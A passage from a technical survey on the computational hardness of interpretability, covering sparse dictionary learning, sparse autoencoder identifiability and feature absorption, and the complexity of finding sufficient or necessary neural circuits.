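Even a perfect search might not return a unique answer. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and also a third direction $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$ for some positive number $\alpha$. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 \;=\; (1+\alpha)\, f_1 + f_3 .$$

Both sides describe the same activation exactly, with two active latents and no negative weights. (Scaling $f_3$ to unit length changes its weight but not the argument.) Sparsity and reconstruction error therefore don't distinguish them, but a person who reads off the active latents would explain the activation differently depending on which side they read.

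Three latents in one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, roughly follow this pattern. Judging by the latents' automatic labels, one code describes the activation purely in terms of symbols, while the other includes the expression of inability. But $\alpha$ is only about 0.01 here, so $f_2$ and $f_3$ point in almost the same direction, and the contrast may come more from unreliable labels than from a real choice between explanations.

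Two very sparse exact codes can tie only if a few of the dictionary's columns are linearly dependent. In a generic dictionary, any set of columns no larger than the number of dimensions is linearly independent, so if an exact code uses fewer than half as many columns as there are dimensions, no other exact code is as sparse. Dictionaries trained on related concepts may well contain such dependencies, though. Autoencoders also never reconstruct perfectly, so in practice every code within the error tolerance counts, including those that swap one latent for a close neighbour.

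Breaking a tie requires another rule. L1 relaxation selects the code with the smaller total weight, which here is $f_1 + f_2$. Another proposal is to choose the code that takes the fewest bits to write down, given how often and how strongly each latent is active, so an unusually large weight takes more bits. An ordinary autoencoder has no explicit rule. It returns whichever code its encoder produces, and another encoder trained for the same dictionary could return the other.

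## Learning the dictionary

The coding problem takes the dictionary as given, but training an autoencoder means finding the dictionary as well. Let the columns of a matrix $Y$ be the activations and the columns of a matrix $X$ their codes. For a dictionary with $n$ columns, the ideal version of the task is

$$\min_{D,\,X}\ \|X\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad DX = Y,$$

where $\|X\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights in all the codes together.

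The limit on $n$ matters because, with one column per activation, we could set $D = Y$ and give every code a single non-zero weight, as with the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about. In practice, activations far outnumber columns.

### Hard even when coding is easy

Tillmann proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) that this problem is NP-hard even for square dictionaries, which have as many columns as the activation space has dimensions. If the columns of a square dictionary are linearly independent, each activation has exactly one code, which is easy to find by solving linear equations, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the dictionary.

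The proof is a reduction from *matrix sparsification*. The input is a matrix $M$, and the goal is an invertible matrix $B$ that leaves as few non-zero entries as possible in $BM$. For example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has seven non-zero entries, but subtracting the second row from the first leaves only four. To turn this into a dictionary problem, let $Y = M$ and ask for a square dictionary. If the rows of $M$ are independent, $D$ must be invertible, so $X = D^{-1}M$. The dictionary with the sparsest codes therefore gives the best $B$, namely $D^{-1}$. Earlier work had shown that sparsification is NP-hard even for matrices of zeros and ones, so the difficulty doesn't depend on large or finely tuned numbers.

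The reduction preserves the number of non-zero weights, so limits on approximation also carry over. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of $2^{(\log m)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ of the sparsest, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. This assumes, as Amaldi and Kann did for coding, that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms. Tillmann left open whether the yes-or-no version of the problem is in NP. The obvious evidence for a yes answer to an instance is a pair $D$ and $X$, but it was unclear whether there is always a pair with entries short enough to check quickly.

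Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, studied a different version of the problem, which minimises squared reconstruction error with at most $s$ non-zero weights per code. They proved that this version is NP-hard even with two dictionary columns and one non-zero weight per code.

Their proof hides a graph problem in the data. Give every edge of a graph an arbitrary direction, and turn each of its $N$ nodes into an activation with one entry per edge: 1 if the edge leaves the node, −1 if it enters, and 0 otherwise. One more entry, very large and the same for every node, forces all the non-zero weights to be nearly equal. Each activation must then use one of the two columns almost unchanged, so choosing codes amounts to splitting the nodes into two groups, $P$ and $Q$. The best column for a group is the average of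 its members, and the total squared error is then close to

$$2|E| - N\,\frac{|E(P,Q)|}{|P|\,|Q|},$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $|E(P,Q)|$ the number that run between the groups. Minimising the error therefore means finding the split with the largest ratio, which is an NP-hard problem called densest cut.

Here too, coding is easy because a program only has to compare each activation with two columns. For any fixed $s$, it could try every set of $s$ columns in polynomial time. Dictionary learning would remain hard even if we could solve every coding problem.

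### What the proofs leave out

Neither theorem exactly matches the problem of training a sparse autoencoder. Tillmann's version requires perfect reconstruction, which autoencoders don't achieve. Razaviyayn and colleagues' version is close to the objective of a TopK autoencoder, but it allows any code within the budget, while an autoencoder can use only codes its encoder produces. This restriction changes the problem, so a hardness proof for one version doesn't automatically apply to the other.

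The data could matter even more, because the activations in these proofs encode graphs, which a real network's activations presumably don't. If each of the network's activations is a sum of a few feature directions, those directions are a planted solution to the dictionary problem, and an algorithm may be able to find them from the regularities they leave in the data.

### Sparse data can make the problem easy

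In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave the first efficient algorithm proven to recover the dictionary, for the square case that Tillmann later proved hard. They assumed that each weight is non-zero with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and that non-zero weights have random values, equally likely to be positive or negative. With high probability, about $n \log n$ activations are then enough to determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns.

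Their algorithm looks at rows instead of columns. A row of $X$ lists the values of one feature across all the activations. Since $X = D^{-1}Y$, each row of $X$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $Y$. Mixing two rows of $X$ usually produces more non-zero entries, because two features are seldom active on the same activations. So the rows of $X$ are the sparsest vectors that we can make by combining rows of $Y$. To find them, the algorithm repeatedly solves

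$$\min_w\ \|w^\top Y\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r^\top w = 1,$$

where $r$ is the sum of two activations and the constraint rules out $w = 0$. Each of these is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Finally, the algorithm keeps the sparsest independent results.

This works with high probability if each activation has at most about $\sqrt{n}$ active features. Methods of this kind fail beyond roughly $\sqrt{n \log n}$ active features. The original guarantee needed about $n^2 \log^2 n$ activations. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) reduced the number to about $n \log n$ by slightly modifying the algorithm.

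Interpretability needs dictionaries with more columns than dimensions. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, learned such dictionaries by comparing pairs of activations. If the dictionary has low coherence, two activations with no feature in common have an inner product close to zero, so a large inner product indicates a shared feature. The algorithm links such pairs and looks for large clusters, each containing the activations that share one feature. An activation belongs to as many clusters as it has active features. Within a cluster, the activations vary most along the direction of the shared feature, which gives a first estimate of that feature's column. The method runs in polynomial time and allows about $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ active features in $m$ dimensions, provided this is also well below $\sqrt{n}$.

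Gemma-2-2B has $m = 2{,}304$ dimensions, so $\sqrt{m}$ is 48 and $\sqrt{m}/\log m$ is about 6, ignoring unknown constants. Autoencoders for language models often have 50 or more active latents. Later algorithms allow much denser codes. *More algorithms for provable dictionary learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm that allows up to $m$ divided by a power of $\log m$ nonzero entries, but it runs in quasi-polynomial time. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that allows a similar density for dictionaries with the restricted isometry property.

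Practitioners had long used a simpler method, alternating minimisation, which improves the codes and the dictionary in turn. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) proved that versions of this method work too, including some that seem simple enough for a neural network to carry out.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that language models may not satisfy. The 2013 algorithm requires each weight to average zero when active, so that chance overlaps cancel, but autoencoders normally treat feature values as non-negative. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) points out that Spielman and colleagues assumed the active features were chosen uniformly at random. Some later results tolerate limited dependence between features, but in language one feature often implies another.

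### When autoencoders recover the features

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders rather than the algorithms above. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked when an autoencoder can recover the true features. They studied a simplified version without offsets or a sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If overlapping features point in opposite directions or to the corners of a polygon, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the codes can still be wrong.

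Suppose feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. If their values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 1 therefore appears to be the strongest, although feature 2 was. No method could reliably do better from this activation alone, because features with the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

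In their other example, three features point to the corners of a triangle and have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder gives latents of 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses two of the features and leaves an error in the reconstruction. A search over codes would reconstruct the activation better. Because the three directions add up to zero, the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation as the true values, though they are also wrong for the individual features.

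Neither problem arises if only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues proved that, as the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1, the true directions are optimal whenever no two features have a positive overlap. If there are as many latents as features, the solution is also unique, apart from the order of the latents.

That is a much stricter condition on sparsity than the classical algorithms need. But the features in the examples overlap so heavily that the classical theorems wouldn't cover them either. With less overlap, an autoencoder can find most directions even when several features are active at once. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 1,000 synthetic features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active at a time and no positive overlap above 0.1. A TopK autoencoder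 recovered 84.9% of the directions with a similarity above 0.95.

Researchers have also proved positive results for autoencoder training. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an algorithm, Bias Adaptation, that provably recovers all the features under a particular statistical model of the activations. Cui and colleagues proposed a smaller change, a loss that gives less weight to dimensions shared by many features. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over the 12 layers, but a higher score doesn't show that the latents match the true features.

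### Training can get stuck

An autoencoder can learn the wrong dictionary for three reasons. Training may stop before it reaches the lowest possible loss, several dictionaries may share that loss, or the dictionary with the lowest loss may describe the network badly. Better optimisation helps only with the first problem.

Tang and colleagues analysed the loss for sparse autoencoders and two relatives: transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. They approximated it by treating each feature as if it occurred alone. For an autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, this gives

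$$\sum_d M_d\,\big\|w_d - D\,\sigma(E w_d)\big\|^2,$$

where $w_d$ is the direction of feature $d$, $M_d$ reflects how often and how strongly it occurs alone, and $\sigma$ sets some scores to zero.

This loss is *piecewise biconvex*. It is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed and each feature keeps activating the same latents. It isn't convex in both together. The function $(1-ab)^2$ is a simple example of the same property. It is a parabola in $a$ when $b$ is fixed (or a constant if $b = 0$), and likewise in $b$ when $a$ is fixed. But it is zero at $a = b = 1$ and at $a = 2$, $b = \tfrac12$, and positive halfway between them.

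To see how training can go wrong, take two perpendicular features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, that are equally common and never active together. The autoencoder has two latents and keeps only the larger score. Suppose latent 1 gives both features a score of 1 and latent 2 never fires. The decoder then produces the same output for both features, and the output with the least squared error is their average, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The error is $\tfrac12$ for each feature, or 1 in total, while a dictionary with one latent per feature would have no error.

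No small change improves this. With the encoder fixed, the average is already the best output. With the decoder fixed, a score of $s$ for feature 1 gives an error of

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest at $s = 1$, and the same goes for feature 2. Adjusting both together doesn't help, because no single direction can fit two perpendicular features with a total error below 1. Latent 2 can't take over either, since a small change won't raise its score above that of latent 1. The result is one latent that responds to two unrelated features and one *dead* latent that never fires.

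Tang and colleagues proved that the loss has many *partial minima*, points where neither the encoder nor the decoder can be improved on its own. If some encoder can divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent responds to several, there is a partial minimum with that division and a positive loss. Not every partial minimum traps gradient descent. For example, the function $(1-ab)^2$ has one at $a = b = 0$, but increasing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the function. Tang and colleagues don't prove where training ends. Their approximation is also reliable only when the average number of active features is well below one, far fewer than in their own benchmark.

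Their experiment on a language model gives more direct evidence that training stops before reaching the minimum loss. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. In one run, after the first 5,000 steps, they restarted dead latents and pointed them towards directions that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This run reached a lower final loss than the ordinary run.

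### Several dictionaries can fit equally well

A loss of zero doesn't guarantee the right features either. The approximate loss is zero exactly when the decoder rebuilds every feature direction from its code. If there are more latents than features, many encoder-decoder pairs can do this. In a demonstration with four features, Tang and colleagues got a loss close to zero even though none of the latents lined up with a feature.

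We can construct a small case by hand. The features are again $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with non-negative values $a$ and $b$ that may both be positive. Let three latents point along $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If $a \ge b$, then

$$(a, b) = \tfrac{a+b}{2}\,(1,1) + \tfrac{a-b}{2}\,(1,-1),$$

and if $b > a$, the latent along $(-1,1)$ replaces the one along $(1,-1)$. Two active latents are therefore always enough for a perfect reconstruction, and a one-pass encoder can compute the weights. A TopK autoencoder with a budget of two has no reason to prefer the true features. A sparsity penalty would prefer them, because the true dictionary needs only one latent when a single feature is active.

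For real activations we don't know the true features, but we can train an autoencoder twice and compare the results. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on Pythia-160M with TopK autoencoders that had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. After they matched the latents of two runs, the average cosine similarity between partners was 0.81. But for a typical activation, only about 23 of the 40 active latents in one run had an active partner in the other.

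They also proved that a stable dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, every encoder has a rival that reconstructs the activations to the same tolerance but sometimes activates different latents. On the positive side, two runs must nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the latents, if three conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct the activations accurately.
- Each dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of codes built from the combinations of latents that occur in the data.
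- Those combinations, and the weights in them, are varied enough.

The condition on lengths is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. It applies only to combinations that occur, so researchers can estimate from samples how well a dictionary meets it.

Nelson and colleagues then modified the autoencoder to allow negative weights, penalise violations of the length condition and encode in five steps. On synthetic data with random feature directions, the overlap between the active sets of two runs (shared latents as a fraction of those active in either) rose from 0.11 to 0.997. The ordinary TopK autoencoder was at a disadvantage in this test because the synthetic features could have negative values. On Pythia-160M, the same modifications gave the lowest reconstruction error but slightly reduced the overlap, from 0.40 to 0.38. Allowing negative weights without the other changes raised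 the overlap to 0.63, with a slightly higher error.

Tang and colleagues' remedy, *feature anchoring*, uses outside information to choose among the solutions. It starts from some feature directions that researchers already know, and adds a penalty that pulls the first few encoder rows and decoder columns towards them. They tested it on their synthetic benchmark with 16,000 latents, counting only features that they had not used as anchors:

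| Method | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK (budget shared across a batch) | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% |

The gains are consistent but small. Recovery rose much more in a separate test of ReLU autoencoders, from 0% to 100% for 800 features, but that test must have used a similarity threshold well below 0.95. The average similarity between those features and their best-matching latents was only 0.436.

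They also tried anchoring on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For a TopK autoencoder, using the average embeddings of 30 image classes as anchors raised recovery from 0% to 24% and average similarity from 0.52 to 0.85. The true features in this test were also class averages. If the averages resemble one another, a latent anchored to one class may also score well on others, so we can't tell from this test whether anchoring helps find features of a different kind. Anchoring also requires researchers to know some of the features in advance.

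### The sparsest dictionary can be a worse description

Suppose a language model has a feature for the word "short" and another for words that start with S. Whenever the first is active, the second is too. The natural dictionary has a latent for each, and both fire on "short". But an autoencoder can get an equally good reconstruction with a sparser code by adding the "starts with S" direction to the column for "short" and switching off the "starts with S" latent for this word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*.

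If the two directions are perpendicular unit vectors and both features have the value 1, the natural code has two active latents with a total weight of 2. The absorbing code has one active latent, with a weight of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ after we scale its column to unit length. The absorbing code is therefore sparser whether we count active latents or add up their weights.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general feature, as in the example. The features were perpendicular, so overlap between their directions can't be the cause.

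The "short" example comes from one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders. One latent detected words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word itself fired instead. Its column had a component in the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing the "starts with S" component from its column before the ablation eliminated this effect.

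Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, several hundred in all, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Someone relying on a latent to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, could miss the cases that more specific latents had absorbed.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption as a pattern in which training can get stuck. They prove that if an encoder can assign all dog breeds to one latent, another encoder can give one breed its own latent and leave the rest together. But Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in their setting. If this is the main cause of absorption, a better optimiser would produce more of it.

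Agreement between runs wouldn't reveal absorption either. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires that, for any latent, two activations can share that latent and no other. The natural code doesn't meet this condition, because two activations that share "short" also share "starts with S". The absorbing code can meet it, so two runs could agree almost perfectly on a dictionary with absorption.

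Specific features can also merge into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this pays. In their model, each kind of fruit has a direction made up of a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 and a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that is its own. If $k$ fruits are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents give a perfect reconstruction at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. For $k \ge 2$, it is cheaper when

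$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and four active fruits, the threshold is about 0.33. In synthetic data, the switch between the two strategies came within 15% of the predicted point in all 30 settings, and trained TopK autoencoders came close to it in 12 of 16.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the decoders of Pythia-160M autoencoders favoured general over specific directions in families of related words. On families they had not used to develop the measure, its correlation with the predicted ordering was −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. They adopted this measure after finding that the one in their preregistered plan depended mainly on family size.

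Mencattini and colleagues describe a related conflict, which is that the dictionary that best reconstructs activations at a fixed sparsity budget may have polysemantic latents. For image models, they changed the objective so that neighbouring patches tend to share latents, with a separate allowance for local detail. This recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On DINOv2, a vision model, the resulting latents matched recognisable concepts more closely but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

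## Finding the smallest set of neurons behind an output

Given a dictionary of parts, the selection problem is to find the few that account for an output. Most of the theorems about this problem take the parts to be neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned researchers' loose questions about circuits into exact computational problems and worked out how hard many of them are.

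### Origins in neuroscience

Neuroscientists can silence neurons in a living animal and see whether a behaviour persists. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked how many such experiments it would take to find the neurons responsible. A *degenerate circuit* is a set of neurons that can sustain the behaviour when all the others are silent. A *vital set* shares at least one neuron with every degenerate circuit, so silencing it always abolishes the behaviour. Ramaswamy defined six problems about these sets, such as finding the smallest degenerate circuit, and showed that a fast general method for any of them would imply P = NP.

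Unless P = NP, the NP-hardness of the questions rules out answering them with a polynomial number of experiments. The paper goes further and concludes that they need exponentially many, which NP-hardness doesn't establish. Even a number of experiments proportional to the number of neurons would be too many in practice, because most of the species that Ramaswamy considered have more neurons than there are seconds in their lifespans.

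Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that four of the six questions are harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains NP, coNP and $\Sigma_2^p$. In their model, connections between neurons can form loops, so a signal may circulate for an exponential number of steps. Even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-hard. The theorem doesn't apply to feedforward networks, where signals only move from one layer to the next, because one pass through the network answers that question.

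Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, added that even approximate answers are infeasible to find for abstract models of biological networks. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) applied the argument to artificial networks, and the 2025 paper expands on it.

### The questions, stated exactly

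The network $M$ is a multilayer perceptron. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a bias. Hidden neurons apply a ReLU to the total. An output neuron gives 1 if its total is positive and 0 otherwise. A circuit $C$ consists of some of the neurons in $M$ and the connections among them, and it always includes the input and output neurons. $M(x)$ and $C(x)$ are the outputs of the network and the circuit on the input $x$.

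For a given input $x$ and a limit $k$, the main questions are:

- **Sufficient circuit:** is there a circuit of at most $k$ neurons with $C(x) = M(x)$?
- **Ablation:** are there at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output?
- **Clamping:** are there at most $k$ neurons that change the output when we fix them all at a given value?
- **Patching:** given another input $y$, are there at most $k$ hidden neurons that make the network output $M(y)$ on $x$ if we give them the values they have on $y$?
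- **Necessary circuit:** are there at most $k$ hidden neurons that include at least one from every sufficient circuit?
- **Robustness:** given a set $H$ of neurons, does the output stay the same whichever $k$ or fewer of them we remove?

These are the local versions. A global sufficient circuit must match the network on all inputs, and a global ablation set must change the output on all of them.

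| Question | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
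| Neurons that respond to a concept | polynomial time | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | polynomial time | open |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |

Most of the local problems are in NP because we can check a proposed set of neurons by running the network once or twice. Necessary circuits are an exception, since checking one means considering every sufficient circuit. Robustness is in coNP because a single damaging set proves the answer is no.

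### A reduction, step by step

The proof for sufficient circuits starts from *clique*, another of the problems on Karp's 1972 list. Given a group of people and a list of who knows whom, the question is whether some $k$ of them all know each other. Ramaswamy had used the same starting point for a circuit of spiking neurons. The network in the newer proof has four layers, and all its non-zero weights are 1:

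1. A single input neuron receives the input 1.
2. Each person has a neuron, which passes on the 1 from the input neuron.
3. Each pair of people who know each other has a neuron with a bias of −1. If both people's neurons are in the circuit, it outputs $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If one is missing, it outputs 0.
4. The output neuron adds up the pair neurons. Its bias is $-\big(\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2} - 1\big)$, so it gives 1 only if at least $\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$ pairs are active, which is the number of pairs among $k$ people.

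The circuit may have at most $\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$ neurons.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara all know each other, Dan knows only Cara, and $k = 3$. The network has one input neuron, a neuron for each of the four people, a neuron for each of the four pairs who know each other, and one output neuron, ten in total. The output neuron's bias is −2. In the full network its total is $4 - 2 = 2$, so it outputs 1. The budget is eight neurons. Removing the neurons for Dan and the pair Cara–Dan leaves exactly eight. The total is then $3 - 2 = 1$, so the output is still 1.

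Suppose instead that Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cara, Cara knows Dan and Dan knows Ann. This network also has ten neurons, with the same biases and number of connections. The output again requires three active pairs, but any three of these pairs involve all four people, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons. The answer is therefore no, which is correct because no three of these people all know each other.

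The same reasoning works for any $k$. A sufficient circuit needs at least $\tfrac{k(k-1)}{2}$ pair neurons and both people in each pair. Fewer than $k$ people can't form that many pairs, and the budget doesn't allow more than $k$, so the circuit must contain exactly $k$ people who all know each other. A fast algorithm for finding small circuits would therefore solve clique. The network and all its circuits output 0 on the only other possible input, 0, so the global problem is also NP-hard by the same proof.

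The first group of friends also illustrates the difference between a *minimal* circuit, from which we can't remove anything, and the *smallest* one. If we keep all four people and the pairs Ann–Bob, Ann–Cara and Cara–Dan, we get a circuit with nine neurons that gives the right output. It is minimal, because it has only three pairs and each person belongs to at least one of them, but a circuit with eight neurons exists. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows the same problem with an influential set of definitions for language-model circuits. A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those definitions even when a smaller circuit is also all three.

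Adolfi and colleagues list the search for a minimal circuit of at most $k$ neurons as NP-complete for one input. The clique reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard. Membership in NP also requires a quick way to check that a circuit is minimal, which the proof assumes without showing. If some weights are negative, testing the neurons one at a time isn't enough, because removing two together can preserve an output that removing either alone would change. Ramaswamy considered it unclear whether the corresponding problem for biological circuits is in NP.

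### Matching the network on every input

The proof that global sufficient circuits are $\Sigma_2^p$-complete uses another problem with the same "there exists, for all" pattern. The problem is to decide whether some $k$ parts of a long, always-true statement are enough to keep it always true. For example, "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is windy" remains true in any weather if we drop the last part. In the proof, each part combines three conditions, such as "raining and windy and not cold".

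For each condition, the corresponding network has an input neuron, a neuron for the condition and a neuron for its opposite. It also has two neurons for each part of the statement, and it outputs 1 if any part is true. Another neuron blocks the output unless the circuit keeps all the neurons for conditions and their opposites, so the only choice is which parts to keep. A circuit matches the network on every input exactly when the parts it keeps cover every case.

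The difference in class matters in practice because any NP problem can be translated quickly into SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, and SAT programs often solve large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues suggest trying these programs on local circuits. Global circuit problems have no general fast translation into SAT unless NP = coNP.

Even checking a single global circuit is hard. A network can be built to output 1 when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula and 0 otherwise, with a last neuron before the output that activates only when the formula is satisfied. Removing that neuron leaves a circuit that always outputs 0. This circuit matches the network on every input exactly when no input satisfies the formula, and deciding whether this is the case is coNP-complete.

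For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, the paper doesn't prove that the global version is harder than the local one. Most of its global proofs reuse the networks from the local proofs, with weights or biases changed so that the input has no effect. The local and global questions are then the same, so these proofs can establish NP-hardness but can't show that the global version is harder.

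Global robustness is coNP-complete, like the local version, because one damaging set of neurons and one input on which it changes the output are enough to prove that the answer is no. Adolfi and colleagues place the global version in a class larger than coNP and conjecture that the gap found for sufficient circuits extends to the other questions, but it doesn't extend to robustness.

### Counting the circuits

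If sufficient circuits were plentiful, a rough search would probably find one, so it would help to know how many there are. The class #P consists of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and often much harder. A fast method for a #P-complete problem would also give a fast method for every problem in $\Sigma_2^p$.

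In the clique network, each group of $k$ mutual acquaintances corresponds to exactly one circuit within the budget. The number of circuits therefore equals the number of groups, and counting the groups is #P-complete.

Counting minimal circuits can be hard even when finding one is easy. A network for the museum guards could have a hidden neuron for each junction and an output neuron for each corridor. Each output neuron gives 1 if the circuit includes the hidden neuron for a junction at either end of its corridor. A minimal circuit is then a placement of guards that watches every corridor and in which every guard is needed. We can find one by starting with a guard at every junction and removing guards one at a time, as long as every corridor stays watched. But Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting all such placements is #P-complete.

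These theorems concern exact counts. If one in a hundred circuits of a given size worked, we could estimate that fraction by testing a few thousand at random. Sampling fails when working circuits are rare, and a rough search is likely to fail then too.

### Limiting the depth, the weights or the circuit size

NP-hard problems sometimes become manageable when one aspect of the input is small. *Parameterised complexity* studies when this happens. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* with respect to a parameter $p$ if an algorithm solves it in time $f(p) \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the input size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ may grow quickly. Any faster-than-polynomial growth in the running time then depends only on $p$.

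Placing $k$ museum guards is an example. A program can pick any unwatched corridor, try a guard at each end in turn, and repeat for the corridors still unwatched. This takes roughly $2^k \cdot n$ steps, or about a million for $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Trying every set of $k$ junctions takes about $n^k$ steps, or $10^{30}$. Nobody knows a method of the faster kind for clique, which belongs to a family of problems called W[1]-hard. None of these problems is fixed-parameter tractable unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

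The clique network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. Its biases and the size of the requested circuit depend only on $k$. Only the width of the layers grows in this construction. So if FPT ≠ W[1], the search for a sufficient circuit isn't fixed-parameter tractable even when all the other parameters are small at once. If we limit both depth and width, the problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable, but only because the whole network is then small enough to try every subset of its neurons.

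Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for the other hard questions, though the list of parameters varies. Clamping is hard even with a single hidden layer, and so is finding the fewest input values that determine the output regardless of the other inputs.

The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] is stronger than P ≠ NP. The claim that a small circuit is no easier to find depends on this stronger assumption, but the NP-hardness results don't. Those results already cover shallow networks with small weights, because the clique network always has four layers and weights of 0 or 1.

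### Which approximations are ruled out

A circuit slightly larger than the smallest might be just as useful. For the NP-hard searches for sufficient, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary sets, Adolfi and colleagues rule out five kinds of polynomial-time approximation:

- an algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum
- a *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, which can get within any percentage of the optimum that we choose, at the price of a longer running time
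- an algorithm that is always fast and gives wrong answers for only a small number of inputs
- a randomised algorithm that is always fast and very probably correct
- a randomised algorithm that is always correct and very probably fast

The paper only sketches the argument for the last three, and that argument relies on assumptions beyond P ≠ NP. The "small number" of wrong answers is also a much stricter limit than a small percentage. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, while theorems of this kind usually allow only polynomially many errors. A program that failed on one network in a million would exceed that limit, so the result doesn't rule out such a program.

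For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, the proofs go further and show that it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution within any fixed factor of the smallest size, such as 10 times. In one of the ablation proofs, the output changes only if the removed neurons include at least one from each of many overlapping groups, which is equivalent to the set cover problem. Solutions have the same sizes in both problems, so the known limits on approximating set cover also apply to ablation, and it is NP-hard to guarantee any factor below some constant multiple of $\ln n$.

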